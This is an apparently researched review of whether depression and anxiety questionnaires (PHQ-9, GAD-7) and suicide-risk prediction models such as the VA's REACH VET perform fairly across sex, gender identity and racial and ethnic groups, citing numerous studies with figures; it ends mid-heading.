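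Reich and colleagues also found that the same improvement in depression changes the PHQ-9 score by different amounts, depending on how severe the depression was at the start. Among Germans with no migration background, an improvement of 1.5 standard deviations lowered the expected score by 13.5 points if the person started out severely depressed, but by only 7.5 points if they started at an average level. A group that enters treatment more depressed can therefore appear to improve more than another group when the real improvement is the same, even if the questionnaire has no bias between groups.

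Comparisons between countries also mostly suggest that the PHQ-9 measures the same thing in each. Caldichoury, Morales-Asencio and colleagues (2025), in *Factorial invariance of the Spanish version of the PHQ-9*, tested 12,124 adults in 15 Latin American and Caribbean countries and found strict invariance by country and by sex. They recruited online, largely through universities, hospitals and professional associations, so the result is weaker evidence about people with little schooling or no internet. Zhou and colleagues compared 413 students in China with 416 in Germany and found partial scalar invariance for both the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7. After allowing for the questions that worked differently in the two groups, they found similar levels of depression and anxiety in both.

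### Women and men

*Measurement invariance of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 across males and females* (Saunders, Moinian and colleagues, 2023) used first assessments of 165,872 patients, two-thirds of them women, at eight NHS Talking Therapies services in London, which rely on these scores. Both questionnaires passed every level of invariance testing. They passed again when the researchers matched 46,249 men with women of similar age, ethnicity, employment, neighbourhood deprivation and medication use.

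The largest drop in fit came at the scalar stage, where the CFI fell by 0.006. This is within the limit, but Saunders and colleagues take it as a hint that women and men may answer some questions slightly differently. The model's overall fit is a bigger concern. It was only just acceptable to begin with, and in the matched sample the CFI slipped to 0.896, below the conventional minimum of 0.90. Similar fit for women and men does not show that the model describes either group well. The study also covers only patients' first scores, so it does not test whether the questionnaires remain comparable after therapy, which may change how people understand the questions.

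Other results mostly agree. Villarreal-Zegarra, Copez-Lonzoy and colleagues (2019), in *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)*, found strict invariance by sex, education, wealth and rural or urban residence in a national survey of 30,449 Peruvians. *Factor structure, measurement invariance, and concurrent validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* reports scalar invariance between men and women for both questionnaires among psychiatric outpatients in Norway.

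Studies in South Korea and South Africa found partial exceptions. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire-9 depression scale*, analysed a national survey of 5,347 Korean adults and had to let the sleep question differ between men and women. How strongly the question on suicidal thoughts was tied to depression also varied with education. Tadi, Pillay and colleagues (2022), in *Sex Differences in Depression and Anxiety Symptoms*, studied 1,966 South African students. The PHQ-9 reached scalar invariance between the sexes, but the GAD-7 reached only metric invariance, so researchers can compare how closely anxiety tracks depression in each sex but not average anxiety.

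These findings cover people recorded as male or female. The London services' forms offered no other option during the period Saunders and colleagues studied. Tadi and colleagues cite a study of 16 gender and sexual minority groups in which only cisgender men and women (those whose gender matches their sex at birth) reached strict invariance on the PHQ-9. Evidence that the questionnaire works for women and men in general therefore does not show that it works as well for transgender patients.

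### The GAD-7 across cultures

There is much less evidence on the GAD-7. Mantzari, Botella-Juan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-cultural validity of the generalized anxiety disorder 7-item scale (GAD-7)*, searched four databases and read 76 papers in full. Of these, 67 covered only one cultural group, so they could not compare groups. The remaining nine studies had 11,894 participants from about 20 groups.

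Seven of the nine studies (78%) supported the GAD-7, so the review rates its cross-cultural validity as sufficient. The review's method requires at least 75% of studies to be favourable, and one more unfavourable study would have lowered the share to 70%.

Both unfavourable studies concerned Black participants, one in the United States and the other in South Africa. In the American study, by Parkerson and colleagues, Black students with high anxiety scored lower on the GAD-7 than White and Hispanic students with similar symptoms, so a cut-off would miss more of the Black students who most needed help. Sriken, Johnsen and colleagues (2021) also tested American undergraduates, but found the GAD-7 invariant by race. Mantzari and colleagues consider the biases too small to call the whole scale into question. One student study on each side is too little evidence either to adjust Black patients'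 scores or to assume that they need no adjustment.

Five of the nine studies examined individual questions, and three of those five flagged the same one, about feeling nervous, anxious or on edge. Mantzari and colleagues suggest several reasons, including stigma and differences in how people describe anxiety. This question is the most general on the form, so answers to it may depend most on what people understand by words like "anxious".

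This evidence has large gaps. By the review's count, only one study took place outside the United States and Europe, though Zhou and colleagues drew half their sample from China, and *Measuring Anxiety Among Latino Immigrant Populations* (Sahbaz, Cox and colleagues, 2024) included Venezuelans in Colombia. None of the nine studies focused on refugees, religious groups, or people from South Asia or the Middle East. Researchers have validated Arabic and Urdu versions of the GAD-7, but validation within one population cannot show that a score of 8 means the same in that population as it does in London.

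Studies of new translations often don't show whether scores can be compared across languages. *Adaptation to San Martín Quechua and psychometric analysis* (2026) reports that a version of the PHQ-9 in an Indigenous Peruvian language is invariant by sex, age and education. This is good evidence that scores can be compared between Quechua-speaking women and men, but it doesn't show that either group's scores can be compared with those of people who filled in the Spanish form.

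### What the tests cannot detect

An invariance test covers only the questions on the form. A standard questionnaire may omit what psychologists call idioms of distress, the ways of expressing suffering that a person's culture recognises. One example is the "limb blockage" that some Cambodians with anxiety describe. Tadi and colleagues cite research in which depression among Sesotho speakers in South Africa appeared mainly as bodily symptoms, disturbed perception and disturbed thinking. The PHQ-9 has questions about sleep, energy and appetite but none about pain or perception. If its nine questions work well among Sesotho speakers, it will pass the test even if it misses much of their distress.

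In South Korea, the GAD-7 was worse at identifying anxiety disorders than in an earlier study with almost no Asian participants. *The Psychometric Properties and Clinical Utility of the Korean Version of GAD-7* suggests that this may be because the scale leaves out the bodily symptoms through which patients in Asia tend to report distress. The paper acknowledges that this explanation is speculative. Most of its participants were women, and many were in their twenties. Galenkamp and colleagues also cite studies in which people all over the world, including in the West, expressed distress through bodily symptoms.

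Adding questions about bodily symptoms to a questionnaire might capture more of the distress in each group but make the totals harder to compare. Zhou and colleagues also tested the PHQ-15, a companion scale about symptoms such as back pain, dizziness and a racing heart. It failed the scalar test between Chinese and German students even after the researchers let six questions vary.

Religion raises a similar problem, but there is almost no evidence on it. A believer who considers suicide a grave sin might be less willing to admit to thoughts of being better off dead. Another might describe despair as distance from God, which neither questionnaire mentions. These are hypotheses, and none of the invariance studies above compared religious groups. *Assessing anxiety in high-altitude Tibetan communities* (2026) reports no significant difference in average GAD-7 scores by religious affiliation,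 but this doesn't establish invariance, because bias could be hiding a real difference in anxiety.

A fault that affects every question can also escape detection. Suppose that a translator renders "bothered by" as "tormented by" in the instructions, so that people give lower answers throughout. If the effect on each question is in proportion to its loading, the equation becomes:

item score = intercept + loading × (severity − shift) + error

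If something other than milder depression lowers a group's answers to every question, the data look the same as if the group were less depressed by that amount. No analysis of the answers alone can distinguish the two explanations. Tests of whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in every group are good at finding one question that is out of line with the rest, but poor at finding a problem that all the questions share.

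Finally, the tests leave out people who never complete the form. The HELIUS researchers reached 55% of the people they invited, and half of those agreed to take part, an overall response rate of 28%. Galenkamp and colleagues warn that people with the poorest mental health or the weakest Dutch may be among those missing. They also excluded 174 people who left the whole PHQ-9 blank. People excluded for missing data more often had low or unknown education than the rest of the sample, and the largest share were of Ghanaian origin. The London sample included only patients who had reached a first assessment.

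### How much of the worry is justified?

The evidence does not support a general distrust of PHQ-9 totals. In comparisons between women and men, and between the large ethnic groups studied in the Netherlands and Germany, the detectable bias is small relative to the differences in depression. A developer who finds that a model performs worse for Turkish patients should look for other causes before attributing the gap to the questionnaire. There is more reason for concern about the GAD-7 in Black patients, where results conflict, and about refugees, religious minorities and speakers of less common languages, for whom there are few or no results.

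Even a well-supported questionnaire can yield poor labels. A bias too small to matter for a group's average can still move people across a cut-off, as in the example of 11 and 9. This happens most often where many patients score close to 10. Developers can reduce the problem by training a model on the full score instead of a yes-or-no label.

The cutoffs for judging model fit are also open to doubt. *Psychometric assessment and exploratory scale refinement of the Generalized Anxiety Disorder 7-item* (2026), a study of young people in Sweden, reports a CFI of 0.992 for the one-factor model of the GAD-7, which is excellent by the usual cutoffs. When the researchers calculated cutoffs suited to their own data, the same model failed. They did not compare cultural groups, so this does not overturn the invariance results, but it suggests that some of the passing results are less secure than they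 appear.

The best check would be to compare the questionnaire scores with an independent diagnosis in each group, but Reich and colleagues had no diagnostic interviews. Galenkamp and colleagues cite an earlier study that used a standard interview and found depressive disorders in 15% of people of Turkish origin and 4% of people of Dutch origin, which broadly matches the pattern in the PHQ-9 scores. But they also cite research in which five questions in that interview worked differently for the two groups.

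## Are women missing from the data, or only from what it records?

Women are often the majority in mental health data. They made up two-thirds of the 165,872 London therapy patients whose questionnaires Saunders and colleagues tested. But they are a small minority in US military data. *Predicting suicides after outpatient mental health visits* describes a US Army model that covers only men, because men account for the vast majority of such suicides.

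Even a dataset with thousands of women may have no variable for domestic violence or complications of pregnancy. The argument over REACH VET, a suicide-risk model that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used since 2017, involves both missing variables and low numbers of women. Women are a small share of VA patients, and critics say the model left out the risks they face.

### How REACH VET works

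McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* describes how the VA built the model. Researchers took all patients who died by suicide between 2009 and 2011, along with 1% of those who survived each month. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives each variable a weight and adds up the results to estimate a patient's risk. This early version had 381 variables.

Kessler, Hwang and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a practical suicide risk prediction model for targeting high-risk patients*, reduced these to 61 and found about the same sensitivity. To choose the 61, the VA used a method called the elastic net, which looks for the weights *b* that minimise:

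prediction error + λ × [α × Σ|*b*| + ½(1 − α) × Σ*b*²]

Everything after the plus sign is a penalty on large weights. λ sets its size, and α sets the balance between its two terms. The Σ|*b*| term sets the weights of weak variables to exactly zero, which removes them. A variable stays in the model only if it reduces the error across all patients by more than it adds to the penalty. Removing variables can help because, as Kessler explains in Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), extra variables improve a model's accuracy up to a point and then start to reduce it.

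The variables kept in the model included recent suicide attempts, emergency visits, certain medications, and diagnoses such as depression. Each month the model scores everyone who has used VA health care in the past two years and flags the top 0.1% at each facility, about 6,700 veterans in all. A coordinator then alerts each flagged veteran's clinician, who reviews their care and contacts them.

### The 2024 investigation

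The Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom that covers women's issues, obtained documents listing the 61 variables. Its *Artificial Intelligence* reported in 2024 that the model gave extra weight to divorced and widowed men but had no similar adjustment for women. The model also left out intimate partner violence and military sexual trauma, meaning sexual assault or harassment during service. Both are linked to suicide among women veterans. About one in three women and one in 50 men report military sexual trauma to their VA provider.

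Matthew Miller, who led suicide prevention at the VA, told The Fuller Project that officials had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, but left it out because others were stronger predictors of suicide. He added that divorce and widowhood predicted suicide in men but not in women. In Nextgov/FCW's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women*, a VA official denied that the model favoured men but acknowledged that being male "does have a positive value".

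A positive weight for men can be justified, because male veterans die by suicide at a higher rate than female veterans and a model that ignored sex would tend to overestimate women's risk. The omission of trauma and partner violence is harder to judge, partly because the VA declined to give The Fuller Project data on the veterans it had flagged.

The nearest public figure comes from *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025), which covers 266,246 observations of veterans in the top 0.3% of risk. Men accounted for 92.3% of these observations, so women made up nearly 8% of this high-risk group, compared with roughly a tenth of VA patients. The comparison is loose because the figures cover different years and the group extends beyond the top 0.1%. But it suggests the original model did flag some women, even without variables specific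 to them.

### How selection can drop a risk that matters to women

Even if Miller's explanation is true, the omission could still harm women. Suppose trauma doubles women's risk of suicide and has no effect on men's. In this example, the shares of women and men who report trauma match the VA's screening figures, but the other numbers are invented.

| | Patients | Suicides in a year | Rate per 100,000 |
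|---|---|---|---|
| Men with recorded trauma | 18,000 | 9 | 50 |
| Men without | 882,000 | 441 | 50 |
| Women with recorded trauma | 30,000 | 12 | 40 |
| Women without | 60,000 | 12 | 20 |
| Everyone with recorded trauma | 48,000 | 21 | 44 |
| Everyone without | 942,000 | 453 | 48 |

In the bottom two rows, trauma appears slightly protective. Most patients with recorded trauma are women, and women have a lower suicide rate to begin with.

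A model that includes sex, as REACH VET did, avoids this distortion. But if it has a single weight for trauma, that weight averages a doubling of risk in women with no effect in men, which in this example gives an increase of about 30%. Women also account for only 24 of the 474 deaths, so better predictions for them do little to lower the total error, and the penalty could then remove the trauma variable.

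A combined variable, "trauma and female", would solve the averaging problem. REACH VET already had such combinations for divorced and widowed men. According to McCarthy, the researchers included interactions "known to be important", so the choice depended on earlier research. If that research was mostly about men, the model would have the same gaps. Miller's explanation, as The Fuller Project reports it, does not mention whether anyone tested trauma separately in women.

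Under-reporting also makes trauma look less important as a risk factor for suicide. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* says that anonymous surveys put the share of women veterans with military sexual trauma at more than two in three, twice the share who tell their provider. If the true suicide rates were 40 per 100,000 with trauma and 20 without, and only half of the women with trauma disclosed it, the women whose records show no trauma would be an even mix of the two groups, with a rate of 30. Trauma would then appear to raise the risk by a third, even though it doubles it.

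That calculation assumes that women who disclose trauma have the same risk as those who do not. *Factors associated with military sexual trauma (MST) disclosure during VA screening* (2023) compared women's survey answers with their VA records at 12 facilities to identify factors associated with non-disclosure. If disclosure depends on a woman's experience of VA care, for example, the recorded variable partly measures trust in the VA.

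The same concern applies to variables based on service use. *Mental health care may not keep pace with needs of women veterans* (Schoenherr, 2026) reports on a survey of veterans who served after the September 2001 attacks. Women reported substantially more mental health and substance use problems than men, but their number of mental health appointments did not rise. A model that treats frequent service use as a sign of risk could underestimate these women's needs.

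### Would adding the variables be enough?

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, studied veterans in contact with the criminal legal system. REACH VET had no variable for such contact, yet these veterans made up 11.8% of the people it flagged and only 0.8% of VA patients. Other variables evidently captured much of their risk. Diagnoses and past suicide attempts might also capture much of the risk among women with military sexual trauma.

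In *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) then tried to improve the model for this group. Retraining it on these veterans alone reduced the share of suicides and suicide attempts it missed from 55.1% to 52.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Next they added four predictors that clinicians considered important for the group, including family discord and severe pain, but the share missed rose slightly, to 53.6%.

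Veterans in the legal system have one of the highest suicide rates of any VA group, so a ranking by risk puts many of them near the top. It puts few women there because their rate is lower. In the invented table, even women with recorded trauma have a lower rate than the average man. Adding the "trauma and female" variable would make these women's estimates more accurate without moving many of them into the top 0.1%.

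The VA could flag the top 0.1% of women and the top 0.1% of men separately. This would guarantee women a share of the places, but if the estimates are accurate, it would also pass over some men in favor of women at lower risk. Better data cannot settle whether the VA should accept that tradeoff.

The choice of outcome also affects who ranks as highest risk. Dhaubhadel, Ganguly and colleagues (2024), in *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans*, trained models on VA records to predict either suicide alone or a combined outcome of suicide, attempted suicide and overdose. Women's risk of suicide alone was much lower than average, but their risk of the combined outcome was close to average, so a ranking based on the combined outcome would probably flag more women than one based on suicide alone.

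In the two-year group that Dhaubhadel and colleagues studied, a penalised regression also kept more variables when it predicted the combined outcome (308) than when it predicted suicide alone (51). The group had 24,446 combined outcomes but only 2,812 suicides. Many variables dropped out of the suicide model because there were too few deaths to show whether they mattered, so their absence is only weak evidence that they don't.

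There is a practical argument for counting attempts too. An earlier evaluation found that entering the REACH VET programme was associated with a 5% reduction in recorded suicide attempts. Neither that evaluation nor the later one by Dent and colleagues found an association with fewer suicides, although Dent and colleagues warn that theirs could have missed a small effect. They suggest the programme may be less effective for men and for people who use more lethal methods. If so, ranking patients by risk of death would direct much of the programme's effort to those it helps least.

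### The 2025 version

In 2025 the VA introduced REACH VET 2.0, which added military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as variables and removed race and ethnicity. While revising the model, the VA also considered pregnancy, endometriosis, fibroids and ovarian cysts. It told Nextgov/FCW that it would test the new model for bias before using it.

*Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* presents the new version. According to a summary of the study, researchers developed it using data from more than 7 million veterans and 650 predictors, over ten times as many as the original had. The summary reports "equitable performance across demographic groups" but gives no separate results for women and men.

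Those results matter because "equitable" could mean several things. A model's predicted risks could match actual rates equally well in both sexes even if it flagged very few of the women who later died by suicide. Dhaubhadel and colleagues showed that good calibration by sex is possible in VA data. Showing that a model flags the same share of women's suicides as men's would be much harder.

Harris and colleagues found that the original model flagged an average of 3.4 of the 179 veterans who died by suicide each month, a sensitivity of 1.9%. If one in 20 of the roughly 41 veterans flagged each year were women, there would be only two women a year, far too few for a reliable estimate. With attempts included, the flagged group had about 325 cases a month, so men and women could be compared within a year or two.

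### When women are the majority

Having more women in a dataset does not ensure accurate predictions for them. *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data* (de Hond, van Buchem and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 16,159 patients in California, 53% of them women. Its model estimated the risk of a depression diagnosis within a month of starting chemotherapy or radiotherapy. The AUC was almost the same for women (0.74) and men (0.73), but the model underestimated women's risk and overestimated men's.

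In these data, 3.2% of women and 2.2% of men received a diagnosis. A model that gave everyone the average risk of 2.7% would also underestimate women's risk and overestimate men's. The actual model included sex as a variable, so it could have learned the difference. However, its fitting method, like the closely related elastic net, shrinks weights towards zero, which may have pulled the estimates for both sexes towards the average.

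De Hond and colleagues suggest other explanations, including differences in how often clinicians record depression and symptoms that the data left out. Women more often report appetite problems, for instance, while men more often have alcohol or drug problems. Chance may also have contributed, because only 156 patients in the test set had a diagnosis. If a clinic offered help to everyone with a predicted risk above 3%, it would miss some women whose true risk was just above that level. De Hond and colleagues propose recalibrating the model within each group.

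Another option is to train a separate model for each sex. *Artificial intelligence and suicide prevention*, a systematic review, describes a Danish study that predicted suicide separately in men and women, with AUCs of 0.80 for men and 0.88 for women. In *Impulsivity and aggression in suicide across age and sex*, the only predictor selected for men was a history of aggression, while those selected for women were younger age, impulsivity and not living with children. These lists may exaggerate the difference between the sexes, because the same selection method can choose different variables by chance.

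*Explainable AI for suicide risk detection*, a study of crisis-line chats, found much less contrast. Past suicide attempts were the strongest sign of risk in women and hopelessness the strongest in men, but each came second in the other sex and the estimates overlapped.

Separate models also have less data to learn from. In *Development and external validation of a short prognostic screening instrument for PTSD*, models for each sex did well on the data used to develop them but poorly on new patients, especially women. Dhaubhadel and colleagues expect a single flexible model to predict suicide better than separate ones, because there are so few deaths in the data.

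### Men in mental health data

Men can also be scarce in the data. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients* used Florida health records to study 5,578 people with PTSD who were prescribed opioids. Of these, 83.2% were women, leaving about 940 men. If men had suicide-related outcomes at the same rate as the whole group (12.7%), about 120 would have had one, including about 40 in the third of the data reserved for testing. The model's overall sensitivity was 65%, but with so few cases, an estimate for men alone would have a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points.

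The London therapy data include more than 50,000 men, a minority of the patients but plenty to test a model on. The greater concern is which men are included. If men tend to seek help only when severely ill, a model trained on therapy patients will learn little about milder depression in men.

Men who do enter the data may under-report their symptoms. In the London tests, the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 worked similarly in women and men, but such tests cannot detect a tendency to understate every answer. McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides in one VA analysis were among patients who had denied suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9. Most VA patients are men, so this fits the idea that men conceal distress. But the figure is not broken down by sex, and some of these patients may have become suicidal only after answering.

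Under-reporting would also affect how to interpret the cancer study, because De Hond and colleagues judged the model against recorded diagnoses. If clinicians miss more depression in men than in women, some of the model's apparent overestimates for men may be correct. Recalibrating the model to match men's recorded rate would then build the missed diagnoses into its predictions.

### Patients recorded only as male or female

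De Hond and colleagues' data, like the London services', recorded sex only as "male" or "female". These categories cannot identify transgender patients, and they mislabel non-binary patients. A developer can therefore report results for both sexes without knowing how well the model works for transgender or non-binary patients.

The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* adds that the original REACH VET did not account for gender identity or sexual orientation. The VA's own researchers had found that transgender veterans die by suicide at twice the rate of other veterans, and that gay, lesbian and bisexual veterans are also at higher risk. The researchers must therefore have been able to identify at least some of these veterans, even though the model had no variable for them.

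A two-value field can also make a risk score depend on paperwork. The original REACH VET gave a positive weight to being male, so a transgender woman's score would fall if she corrected her record from "male" to "female", even though her risk had not changed. If she was divorced or widowed, she would also lose the extra weight for divorced or widowed men.

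## Do prediction models work less well for some racial and ethnic groups?

The VA has published few results for REACH VET by sex, but researchers have published more on race and ethnicity. Much of the debate goes back to a 2021 study in which Yates Coley and colleagues tested two models for predicting suicide deaths on records from seven US health systems. Both models worked well for White, Hispanic and Asian patients and worse, sometimes much worse, for everyone else. Later studies, mostly of suicide attempts rather than deaths, have generally found smaller differences.

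### The study that raised the question

Coley and colleagues trained two models to predict death by suicide within 90 days of an outpatient mental health visit. They used 13,980,570 visits by about 1.4 million people, with half of the patients for training and half for testing. The data included 3,143 visits followed by such a death, among 768 patients. One model was a logistic regression, and the other was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can learn that a risk factor matters more in one group than in another. Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021) reports that the team expected the random forest to be more accurate across racial groups, but it was not.

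| Race or ethnicity | Visits followed by suicide | Rate per 10,000 visits | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 187 | 2.99 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Not recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 0.640 | 0.676 |

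The gaps in sensitivity were wider. If a clinic acted on the 10% of visits that the logistic regression scored highest, it would catch 62.2% of the visits that preceded a White patient's suicide, but only 27.5% for patients with no recorded race and 10.0% for Black patients. *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, 2021) reports that at a stricter cut-off, the top 5% of visits, one of the models caught nearly half of suicides among White patients and about 7% among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

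An AUC of 0.775 for Black patients is respectable, but sensitivity was only 10%, probably partly because the recorded suicide rate for Black patients was about a fifth of the rate for White patients. The models could use race as a variable. A model that gives Black patients lower scores to match their lower rate will put few of them in the top tenth, even if it ranks them fairly well against each other.

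Chance may also explain part of the difference. On average, each suicide in the data followed about four visits. At that ratio, the 65 visits by Black patients represent about 16 deaths and the 21 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients about five, and only around half of those deaths were in the test data. The 95% interval for the 10% sensitivity runs from 0% to 23%. This is still far below the figure for White patients, but the exact number is uncertain.

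Chance is a much weaker explanation for the models' poor performance among patients with no recorded race. These patients had the highest suicide rate of any group and more visits followed by suicide than Asian patients, for whom both models worked well. Walter Wilson, who chaired the American Psychiatric Association's council on minority mental health, told Psychiatric News that they might distrust health services, or might have so little contact with them that nobody had recorded their race. Either would also leave the models with less data about them.

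### What might have gone wrong

Coley and colleagues suggest several causes. Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients face barriers to mental health care, so their records contain less information about risk. Those who reach care are less likely to get a diagnosis or treatment, so someone with depression may have no diagnosis on file. Officials may also record some suicides as accidents, which would make the labels wrong. Training also maximises accuracy over the whole population, so White patients, the largest group, influence the model most.

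These causes would need different remedies, but the study cannot separate them. Gregory Simon, a co-author, told Psychiatric News the same and added that the sample might have been too small.

Some separate evidence makes it more plausible that the low suicide rate among Black patients in Coley's data is partly a recording error. *Using natural language processing to improve suicide classification requires consideration of race* analysed written accounts of violent deaths in 37 US states. The researchers trained models on known suicides and known homicides, then used them to estimate how many deaths of undetermined intent were suicides. According to *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation*, a systematic review, training on accounts of Black people's deaths considerably improved the identification of suicide among Black people. The true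 intent in the undetermined cases is unknown, so the result is an estimate checked against other cases.

### Suicide attempts

Suicide attempts are far more common than suicide deaths, so researchers have more cases to study. In *Performance of a Prediction Model of Suicide Attempts Across Race and Ethnicity*, Papini, Hsin and colleagues (2023) tested how well an existing logistic regression predicted attempts, fatal or not, within 90 days of 1,408,682 mental health visits in Northern California. The AUC was 0.85 overall and varied little between racial and ethnic groups. Healio (2023) reported this result under the headline *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities*.

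The sensitivities in the same article are less reassuring. At a specificity of 95%, meaning that the model left 95% of visits with no later attempt unflagged, it flagged 48% of visits that preceded an attempt by Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. It flagged only 28% for American Indian or Alaska Native patients, although their attempt rate was the highest of any group, at 19.3 per 1,000 visits compared with 6.5 overall. At a specificity of 99%, sensitivity ranged from 7%, for patients whose race was "other" or unreported, to 38%.

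Both results can be true because AUC averages over every possible cut-off, including ones that no clinic would use. A suicide prevention team with time to call one patient in a hundred cares only about the top 1% of the ranking. Papini and colleagues concluded that clinicians should always consider other information alongside the score.

*Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, including Coley, 2023) is a much larger study, covering 25.8 million visits by about three million people in seven health systems. It mainly compared complicated models with a simple one that used about 100 predictors, and the complicated models were barely better. It also reported results by race. For suicide attempts within 90 days of a visit to a mental health specialist, the simple model's AUC ranged from 0.830 to 0.861 across the known racial and ethnic groups, and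 most of the confidence intervals overlapped.

Overlapping intervals do not prove that performance is equal, and some of these were very wide. Still, a range of 0.03 is much smaller than the fall from 0.83 to 0.60 in Coley's table. The choice of model also mattered a little. The random forest did relatively badly for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients (0.805) and for American Indian and Alaska Native patients (0.823, compared with 0.844 for a neural network).

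For deaths, Shortreed and colleagues could not calculate intervals for Black, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients because too few had died by suicide. The published rates imply that, in the specialist test data, fewer than ten of roughly 400,000 visits by Black patients preceded a suicide. The study therefore does not contradict Coley's finding on deaths, but it suggests that the problem is much smaller for attempts. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute similarly reports that an audit of the model its own clinics use, which predicts attempts, found no racial or ethnic disparities in performance.

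Two narrower studies found little difference between Black and White patients. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9 Modified for Teens* reports an AUC of 0.79 for Black adolescents and 0.82 for White adolescents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data included 200 Black adolescents who had attempted suicide, so the study would probably have detected a very large gap.

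The other is the Florida model for people with PTSD who had opioid prescriptions. Huang, Goodin and colleagues (2026) compared its false negatives, false positives, AUC and calibration for Black and White patients and found them similar, both in the original data and in a later group of patients. If Black patients had suicide-related outcomes at the average rate, about 50 had them in the first test and 120 in the second, enough to detect a large gap but not a modest one. The patients were also unusual because they all had a PTSD diagnosis and stable public insurance already, so missed diagnoses and poor access to care, two of the causes that Coley and colleagues proposed, were less likely to affect the model's accuracy. The researchers did not report the same comparison for Hispanic patients.

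### Models built almost without American Indian patients

A model built on almost no American Indian patients should fail in an American Indian population if absence from the data makes models fail. Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) expected roughly that in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*. Working with the White Mountain Apache Tribe, they used the records of 16,835 adults who had used one Indian Health Service unit in the southwestern United States between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 324 had attempted suicide at least once and 37 had died by suicide. After the team removed contacts such as vaccine appointments, where nobody could have discussed suicide, 94% of the remaining patients were American Indian or Alaska Native.

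They applied two published models without retraining them. The first is a random forest from Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. It has 713 variables, many of them counts of billing codes, and its validation sample had no reported American Indian or Alaska Native patients. The second is a logistic regression from the Mental Health Research Network, a group of US health systems. It has far fewer variables, which its developers chose because they were known risk or protective factors. American Indian and Alaska Native patients accounted for 1.1% of visits in its validation sample.

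Haroz and colleagues used the unit's existing screening as the comparison. They counted a visit as identified if the patient had screened positive on a questionnaire or received a diagnosis of suicidal thoughts in the previous 90 days, or had ever made a recorded attempt.

| | AUC, attempt within 90 days | AUC, suicide within 90 days | Visits flagged per true case* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research network model | 0.81 | 0.86 | 50 |
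| Vanderbilt model | 0.68 | 0.63 | 172 |
| Existing screening | 0.66 | 0.48 | 39 |

*For attempts, with each method set to find about 37% of visits that preceded one.

The research network's model did well, with an AUC close to the one Shortreed and colleagues found in a mostly White population. The Vanderbilt model was barely better than screening at predicting suicide attempts. Both models were built on data with almost no American Indian patients, so that alone cannot explain why the Vanderbilt model did worse.

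The AUCs overstate the models' advantage over screening, because screening gives only a yes or a no and so cannot rank the people within each answer. When Haroz and colleagues set the models to find the same share of attempts as screening did, screening flagged 39 visits for every true case and the better model flagged 50. The intervals overlap, so the two performed about equally well. The model's advantage is that a clinic can lower its cut-off to find more cases. The clinic could find half of the visits that preceded an attempt by evaluating 61 visits per true case, or 70% of them by evaluating 123. Screening has no adjustable cut-off, and it identified none of the suicides.

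Both models were badly calibrated at first. Haroz and colleagues corrected this with isotonic regression, which adjusts the predicted risks to match the observed rates while keeping patients in the same order of risk. A health service that relied on the uncorrected predictions would have misjudged how much danger its patients were in.

The team also examined which variables mattered. Body mass index was the third most important variable in the original Vanderbilt model but ranked 810th among the Apache unit's patients. Age fell from first to twelfth. In the research network's model, a recent depression diagnosis was the most important variable in both places. Haroz and colleagues suspect that counts of billing codes transfer poorly because they depend on how each clinic works, and that known risk factors transfer better. This explanation is reasonable but remains a guess, because they had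 only two models to compare.

The result comes from adults in only one tribal community, and the figures for deaths are uncertain. But Haroz and colleagues cite a study in Alaska in which the same network's models were also highly accurate for Alaska Native patients. Coley's AUC of 0.599 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients therefore seems less likely to hold for these groups in general. It may have more to do with the tiny number of deaths in Coley's data, or with the records of a small minority scattered across large health systems.

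Prediction models may not perform well even when most patients belong to the group best represented in the models' original data. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) applied models released by the same research network to 755,322 visits at a health system in Massachusetts. White patients made 84.5% of those visits, compared with 67.2% in the network's own data, but the models' AUCs were only 0.67 in primary care and 0.65 in mental health clinics.

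Retraining a model on local data with the same variables raised the primary care AUC to 0.76. Attempts followed only 0.15% of visits in Massachusetts, about a third of the network's rate, so the patients or the recording of attempts must have differed. A developer who compared only the racial mix of the two populations would have predicted the wrong result in Massachusetts and also for the Apache unit's patients, for whom the better model stayed accurate.

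### Depression on Twitter

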